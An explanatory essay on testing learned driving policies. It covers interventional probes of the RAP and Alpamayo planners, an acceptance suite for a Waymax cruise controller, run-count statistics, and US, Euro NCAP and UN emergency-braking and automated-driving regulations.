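A probe changes an input and measures the effect. Many explanations of learned policies rest on weaker evidence, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from papers that used such maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

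Atrey and colleagues then tested several explanations by changing the game. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The highlighting barely changed, but the agent did much worse when the score jumped around, so the maps could not show how the agent used the score. Enemies also seemed to become more prominent in the maps as they approached the player, but moving them closer or further away barely affected the highlighting.

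*Exploratory Not Explanatory* also warns that an intervention can change too little or too much. Altering pixels may produce an image that the game could never display, while moving the agent changes everything around it. Writing a driving policy's inputs by hand can likewise produce a combination that the simulator could never generate. The tester can reduce this risk by placing a car in the simulator and letting the simulator calculate all seven inputs, as long as nothing else in the scene changes.

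### A planner that stopped when its input was already braking

A probe can also alter one numerical input of a camera-based planner. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such a planner, *RAP*, to imitate human drivers, using camera images and simplified drawings of traffic scenes. RAP came first on four benchmarks and scored 93.8 on NavSim, where human drivers score 94.8. It receives the ego vehicle's recent motion as well as the images.

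Carnegie Mellon University's *Analysis* (2026), a student project, tested how RAP responds to pedestrians. According to its companion page, *Method*, the students used an image editor to add jaywalkers to the front-camera images of 48 recorded scenes, with three crowd sizes per scene, for a total of 144 edited scenes. They ran RAP on each edited scene at several speeds and counted a run as a success if the planned path stopped before the pedestrian. The test was open loop, so RAP had no chance to replan.

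At 3 m/s, RAP stopped in 48.61 percent of the scenes, although the car could have stopped in all of them. When the students set the acceleration input to −2 m/s², as if the car were already braking, it stopped in 96.53 percent. They conclude that RAP can plan a stop but does not brake hard enough in response to the image alone, and that "the failure is not perceptual". They attribute this failure to the training data. In 103,173 training scenes, they found no hard or emergency braking, and the strongest deceleration was 4.84 m/s².

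A simpler possible explanation for the jump to 96.53 percent is that RAP continues whatever acceleration it receives. The table shows what would happen if RAP kept braking at 2 m/s² with or without a pedestrian there.

| Speed input | Time to stop at 2 m/s² | Distance to stop | Scenes in which RAP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | 1.5 s | 2.3 m | 48.61% with recorded acceleration, 96.53% with −2 m/s² |
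| 7.5 m/s | 3.8 s | 14.1 m | 7.64% with recorded acceleration |
| 13.1 m/s | 6.6 s | 42.9 m | Almost none at any acceleration tested |

RAP plans four or five seconds ahead. Starting at 3 m/s, a planner that copied its acceleration input would stop within 2.3 m, short of most pedestrians, but starting at 13.1 m/s it would still be moving at the end of its plan. The results at both speeds fit this explanation.

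Running the same scenes without the pedestrian, but with the acceleration input still at −2 m/s², would show whether the pedestrian or the input causes the braking. If RAP still stopped in about 96 percent of them, the input would be the cause. If it stopped in only a few, the students would have good evidence that RAP recognises the pedestrian and needs only the negative acceleration input to respond. They report no such run for the stopping rates, although they did compare original and edited images in their tests with other obstacles.

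Copying cannot fully explain RAP's behavior. With the recorded acceleration, RAP responded correctly in 29.5 percent of scenes with a group of pedestrians and 12.8 percent of scenes with a single one. Both kinds of scene used the same recordings, so the images probably affected its responses, unless the edits also placed the groups further away. The lack of hard braking in the training data matters more at 13.1 m/s, but it is a poor explanation for the failures at 3 m/s. Stopping from 3 m/s within 3 m takes only 1.5 m/s², and the students class anything below 3 m/s² as comfortable braking.

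Other planners rely heavily on their motion inputs. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues gave VAD blank camera images. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths scored only slightly worse on the usual open-loop metrics. Changing its speed input altered the paths greatly, and an input of 100 m/s produced absurd ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge causal confusion as a limitation of RAP's training method.

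### Separating perception from action

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that the RAP study lacks. The researchers built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane, and used them to test Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. With the obstacle present, 58.1 percent of the planned paths hit it.

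A planner can fail in this way because it does not register the obstacle, because it cannot produce a braking plan, or because the obstacle has too little influence on the plan. Cercola and colleagues tested all three. A simple classifier could tell almost without error from the network's internal image features whether an obstacle was present, so the information was available. They also supplied the obstacle's exact position and nudged the path towards a stop while the network was generating it, leaving the weights unchanged. Collisions in the plans fell to 14.5 percent, which showed that the network could produce braking plans. All the remaining collisions involved obstacles only 8 m away.

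In 120 recordings of ordinary driving, removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The written reasoning had even less effect than the cameras. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

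The planner responded only partially to obstacles. In 24 closed-loop scenes where it had to brake for a stopped car, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which that car drove on, but it still hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes. The comparison runs make this partial response measurable. Senna, another planner tested, chose to slow down or stop in 12 percent of scenes with a hazard and in the same percentage without the hazard. Without this control, the 12 percent could be mistaken for a weak response to the hazard.

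These results make the students' diagnosis of RAP plausible, since a planner can detect a hazard and still fail to act on it. But they don't confirm the diagnosis, because changing RAP's acceleration input doesn't test whether the network detected the pedestrian.

### Faults that a probe would miss

A probe reads the network's output, so it cannot show whether that output reaches the car. In the first failure on Sharaf's list, Waymax's replay controller, which by default drove every vehicle including the ego vehicle, overwrote the policy's action at each step. The total reward was 383.9 in each of 100 episodes, identical to the last digit, even though the policy draws its actions at random and its driving should have varied at least slightly. Comparing rewards exposes this fault only if every episode uses the same scene, because randomly placed hazards would make the rewards vary even when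 the policy controls nothing.

The second failure was in the value network. At that stage, the remaining return fell from about 275 at the first step to about 4 at the last, but the observation did not include the time, so the value network could predict only an average, perhaps 140. Early actions therefore appeared about 135 points better than expected and late actions about 135 points worse, whatever the policy had done. PPO reinforced the early actions and suppressed the late ones, and the policy learned to brake less at higher speeds.

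A speed profile, which plots the car's speed at every step, shows this kind of fault, and a probe across several speeds would show it too. Neither would identify the missing time input as the cause. Sharaf found the remedy in work by Pardo and colleagues and added the elapsed fraction of the episode to the observation. In their pole-balancing task, a value network without time as an input had also learned a constant value, even though the true value fell steadily.

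A probe also could not have found the replayed cars that hit the ego vehicle from behind, because the fault was in the simulated traffic and not in the policy's response to the gap ahead. Sharaf traced it through collision geometry.

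## Fixed sets of driving tests with pass criteria

Inserted hazards and action probes find faults, but a developer also needs a rule for deciding whether a new version of a policy is good enough to use. An acceptance suite provides this rule through a fixed set of behavioural tests with pass criteria set in advance. The developer rejects any policy that fails even one test.

A benchmark average is less strict than an acceptance suite, because a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. Sharaf's final policy avoided contact in four of five tests, which is an average of 80 percent but a failure under an acceptance suite. A training metric covers only the situations that arose in training, while the policy was still changing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suite results can be part of that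 evidence, but whoever writes the safety case must also explain why the tests cover the hazards the vehicle will meet and what happens if a sensor fails.

Researchers who test language software adopted behavioural tests for similar reasons. In *CheckList* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued that average accuracy can hide failures in basic skills, and proposed three kinds of test. The first uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another in a review. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. In the equivalent driving tests, a car should stop for a stalled vehicle, its plan should not depend much on the lighting, and it should become more likely to brake as an obstacle gets closer.

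### What a test has to specify

A test needs a starting state, a rule for how the hazard behaves, a pass threshold, a number of runs and a consequence for failure. The US standard for automatic emergency braking shows how precise the starting state can be. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), includes a test in which a car approaches a stationary one. The test starts when the car is five seconds from a collision:

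L₀ = 5.0 · (v − v_lead)

Here L₀ is the distance between the bumpers in metres, and v and v_lead are the speeds of the two vehicles in m/s. At 80 km/h, L₀ is 111 m. From that distance until the car issues a collision warning, the test driver must keep it within 1.6 km/h of the test speed and 0.3 m of the intended path. The car passes if it stops without touching the other vehicle.

The number of runs matters because results vary between runs. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a manufacturer can pay for two more runs if a car does worse than predicted, and the car has to pass both. A car that fails one run in five would still pass such a test 93 percent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8² = 0.928). A car that fails loses points in Euro NCAP's rating, whereas manufacturers will not be able to sell a new car that does not meet the US standard once it applies.

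In *Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax*, Sharaf describes the hazards and treats any contact as a failure, but doesn't specify the number of runs or what happens when a policy fails. Sharaf calls the suite the project's acceptance criteria, yet treats the final policy's failure on one of the tests as a finding about the training rather than a reason to reject the policy.

### The cruise controller's results

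All five tests are edits of the recorded scene.

| Test | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled vehicle, 75 m ahead | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Stops 10.9 m behind it |
| Slow vehicle (3 m/s), 55 m ahead | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Slows to 3.1 m/s and follows 8.2 m behind |
| Emergency braking: lead vehicle goes from 8 m/s to a standstill | Collides, with 7 steps of contact | Stops 8.5 m behind it |
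| Stop-and-go: stationary lead vehicle drives off | Drives through it at 19.3 m/s | Slows to 3.3 m/s, then speeds up and follows |
| Cut-in: vehicle merges into the lane at 6 m/s | Clips it while passing | Slows from 11 to 5 m/s, but clips it |

The stop-and-go result is the best evidence that the policy adjusts to the vehicle ahead, because a policy that had only learned to stop on every road would not have sped up again.

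A criterion based only on contact would miss that difference. A car that braked fully from the first step and never moved again would pass the stalled-vehicle and slow-vehicle tests, and probably the others too. The stop-and-go test therefore needs a second criterion, such as following the lead vehicle within three seconds of its departure, and the suite needs at least one test on a clear road. The US standard has a comparable check for unnecessary braking, in which the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) when there is a steel plate on the road.

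### Why the policy clipped the merging car

The policy receives information only about vehicles within 3 m to either side of its path, so it cannot detect a car in the next lane until the car enters that band. In the cut-in test, the car appears 15 m ahead at 6 m/s while the ego vehicle is travelling at about 11 m/s. Sharaf attributes the collision to the training. No hazard entered the lane mid-episode during training, so the policy had never been in this state.

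The crash was easily avoidable. If 15 m is the distance between the vehicles' centres and both are 4.7 m long, the gap between the bumpers was 10.3 m. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the car needed to brake at 5² / (2 · 10.3), or about 1.2 m/s², and it can brake at 4 m/s².

Slow braking does not seem to explain the contact. The policy slowed by 6 m/s within two seconds, which takes at least 1.5 seconds at full braking, so it must have reacted quickly. By the present author's calculation, the gap would have shrunk by no more than about 6 m before the speeds matched, leaving about 9 m between the vehicles' centres. Two 4.7 m cars touch only when their centres are less than 4.7 m apart. Either the policy let the gap shrink again afterwards, which fits Sharaf's remark that it settled about 4 m too close, or the merging vehicle was longer than 4.7 m. A plot of the gap over time would show which explanation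 is right.

Sharaf's claim that the policy had never been in this state is probably too strong. The policy receives only the current values of its inputs, which don't show that a car has appeared suddenly. Early in training, versions that braked badly probably ended up 15 m behind a 6 m/s hazard while travelling at 11 m/s. The final policy would rarely get into that position, because the safe speed at 15 m is 6.7 m/s, so its recent training included little experience of recovering from it.

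Sharaf proposes varying when hazards appear in training and how they enter the lane. This would give the policy the practice, but it still could not react to a merging car before the car entered the band. To do that, it would need an input describing vehicles in the neighbouring lanes.

### Braking tests in Europe and the United States

Official braking tests use situations close to Sharaf's, at a much wider range of speeds.

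| | Euro NCAP | US Standard No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Slower car | 30–130 km/h, behind a car at 20–70 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes, behind a car at 20 km/h |
| Braking car | Both at 30–130 km/h, 1 second apart; lead car brakes at 4 m/s² | Both at 50 or 80 km/h, 12–40 m apart; lead car brakes at 0.3–0.5 g |
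| Result needed | Points according to impact speed | No contact |
| Status in December 2026 | In use since January 2026 for a consumer rating | Compulsory from September 2029; proposed delay to September 2031 |

Euro NCAP divides each situation into a grid of speeds and sideways offsets, and the manufacturer predicts a result for every cell. In the protocol's example, a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. Avoiding contact earns full marks, an impact at up to 10 km/h earns three quarters, and an impact above 30 km/h earns nothing. For each of the three situations in the table, a laboratory then checks five randomly chosen cells, three from the standard part of the grid and two from a harder part. The protocol allows 2 km/h for differences between laboratories, so a car that touches the target at less than 2 km/h can keep full marks.

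In tests with a stationary car at 60 km/h and above, the manufacturer can choose to have the laboratory test the warning instead of the automatic braking. A robot presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning to represent a driver's reaction time. The laboratory can also repeat tests with a small variation. In the braking-car test, for example, the lead car may brake 2 m/s² harder, or the car behind may follow half a second closer.

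Sharaf's stalled-vehicle test runs at 73 km/h, which is within both speed ranges. The official tests are much harder in one respect, because a real car has to detect the target with its own sensors.

Sharaf's policy would almost certainly fail the hardest US braking test, whatever it had learned. If both cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the lead car brakes at 0.5 g, the lead car stops in 50.4 m, which leaves 62.4 m for the car behind. Braking at 4 m/s², Sharaf's car needs 61.7 m to stop. If it braked one 0.1 s step late, it would travel another 2.2 m and hit the lead car.

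NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued the US standard in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the agency expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. A carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed to delay the standard by two years. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that early tests of 2025 models indicate current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars in time and so could not sell them. A safety group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking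 Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the introduction of self-driving vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The proposal is open to public comment, so the 2029 date stands for now.

### UN rules for cars that drive themselves

Neither set of braking tests includes a car that merges from the next lane. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does include these cut-ins. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. Drivers can use these systems only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. To get approval, a manufacturer has to pass an audit of its safety approach as well as track and road tests.

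The 2021 version of the cut-in rule, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, applies if the merging car is slower than the automated one, keeps its speed, and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, among other conditions. Where the regulation sets no specific conditions, the system must limit the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

The regulation's general criterion is that the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The system must also anticipate critical situations, such as a vehicle cutting in. Sharaf's policy could not meet this requirement, because it receives no information about a merging car until the car is almost in its lane. The regulation treats a collision as imminent only if avoiding it takes braking of at least 5 m/s². The cut-in that Sharaf's policy failed required only about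 1.2 m/s², so it would not have counted as imminent.

Details of the 2023 text of Regulation No. 157 may have changed, because changes to it were on the agenda of the UN vehicle standards forum in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU. At the same meeting, the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which covers cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation combines a safety case with a safety management system that the manufacturer has to run (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It also gives countries a shared method for validating such vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

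The new regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal for a Global Technical Regulation. The proposal would require simulation, track tests and road tests, a safety case that draws on them, and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer could therefore not rely on a fixed set of track tests alone.

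### Deciding which crashes were avoidable

A ban on preventable collisions requires a way to decide which collisions were preventable. One method is to simulate a reference driver, a model of a competent person, in the same situation and count the crash as preventable if the model avoids it. An annex to Regulation No. 157 describes two such models, in which the driver either does not react or brakes fully on recognising a danger. When researchers applied the models to recorded near-crashes, one generally braked later than the human drivers had. Using a reference driver that brakes later than real people would mean classing some crashes that real people avoid as unpreventable.

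Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Philip Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* criticises this kind of model. Its main example is a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing a minor injury. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Koopman objects that the model tests only how a car reacts once the child is visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the school.

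An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a child steps out 11 m ahead, and every driver brakes at 7 m/s² after reacting:

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 40 km/h | 0.3 s | Hits the child at about 14 km/h |
| Human at the same speed | 40 km/h | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 40 km/h |
| Human who slowed down for the school | 20 km/h | 1.0 s | Stops after 7.8 m |

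The automated car does far better than the human travelling at the same speed, which would count in its favour under a model that starts when the child appears. But a driver with much slower reactions avoids the crash entirely by approaching at 20 km/h.

Koopman quotes Waymo as saying that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. This may be correct, but it compares the two drivers only from the moment the child appeared, so it does not answer the objection. Koopman acknowledges that he does not know whether the car had adjusted its driving to the situation, so his criticism applies to the standard and does not show that this car drove carelessly. US investigators are looking into whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school.

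A better defence of the narrow model is that it produces the same result whoever applies it, whereas people disagree about how slowly a careful driver should pass a school. Koopman himself calls such models useful but incomplete. A tester can make caution measurable by writing it into the pass criterion, for example by requiring the car to drive past a row of parked cars outside a school at no more than 20 km/h.

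Current braking tests cannot measure caution of this kind. In Euro NCAP's test with a child who runs out from behind parked vehicles, the laboratory sets the approach speed, from 10 to 60 km/h. This suits a system that assists a human driver, because the human chooses the speed. If the car chooses its own speed, the test should start earlier and include the approach speed in the result.

### How many clean runs a pass requires

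The 95 percent bound for collision-free episodes also applies to repeated runs of a single test. The 3/n approximation is too inaccurate for very few runs, so the table gives exact values.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean run of a test rules out very little, because Sharaf's policy draws its actions at random and a second run could end differently. Sharaf reports that an episode takes about three seconds to simulate, so 299 runs of each of the five tests would have taken only about 75 minutes.

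Repeating a test helps only if something varies between runs. If the policy always takes its most probable action and the scene stays the same, all 299 runs will have the same result. In that case, the tester should vary the starting distances and speeds slightly, as NeuroNCAP does. The bound then applies to the failure rate over that range of variations.

More runs also make it harder for a good policy to pass. With five tests of 59 runs each, a policy that fails one run in 1,000 would fail at least one run in about 26 percent of attempts at the whole suite. The developer can allow one failure per test by planning 93 runs instead of 59, which gives the same 5 percent bound as no failures in 59. The developer has to choose this rule in advance, because adding runs after seeing a failure weakens the guarantee.

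Physical tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so random checks can miss weak spots. If a car falls short of its predicted result in 4 of 40 cells, a test of three cells chosen at random will miss all four 72 percent of the time.

### Keeping some tests back

The stalled-vehicle test measured generalisation when it exposed Sharaf's seventh failure, because the policy's training had included no stalled vehicles. After Sharaf introduced hazard randomisation, the same test measured only whether the policy had learned what it was trained on.

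| Test | Was the hazard in the final training? | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled vehicle | Yes, half of all hazards were stationary | No |
| Slow vehicle | Yes, the other half moved at up to 8 m/s | No |
| Emergency braking | Partly: similar speeds, but apparently no sudden braking | No |
| Stop-and-go | Partly: stationary vehicles, but apparently none that drove off | No |
| Cut-in | No | Yes |

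The policy failed the test that differed most from its training, so the four passes are weak evidence of how it would handle other unfamiliar hazards. Sharaf also lists the lack of varied roads as a limitation, so the results may not carry over to other roads.

Tests that resemble the training can still check whether a later change has damaged a skill the policy already had. If Sharaf adds merging cars to the training, the cut-in test will serve this purpose too, and the suite will lose its clearest test of generalisation. The developer should then add a test with a different kind of hazard and keep that hazard out of training. For this policy, a suitable hazard would be a lead vehicle that changes lanes and reveals a stopped car.

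A developer who keeps changing training in response to a test's results gradually fits the policy to that test, even if the test scene never appears in training. Sharaf's earlier policies, for example, failed the stalled-vehicle test in three different ways, and each failure led to changes in the hazards or the reward. Held-back tests should therefore run only on versions that the developer is considering for release. Once a failure has led to a change in training, the developer should move that test to the ordinary suite and replace it. Search-based testing can supply candidate replacements.

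Official testers have a similar problem, because manufacturers can design cars around published tests. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's van Ratingen says that the programme has to move away from "single point optimisations". Euro NCAP selects cells at random, which makes it harder to tune a car to a few known speeds. The US standard has the same effect because it allows a test at any speed within a range.

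Testing at random speeds does not show how a car handles a situation missing from the published list. A car that ignored merging vehicles would lose no points in Euro NCAP's frontal-collision tests. Unannounced situations would test generalisation better, but a manufacturer could fairly object if a regulator banned its car for failing an unpublished requirement. That objection is weak against a consumer rating and does not apply when a developer holds back tests of its own policy.
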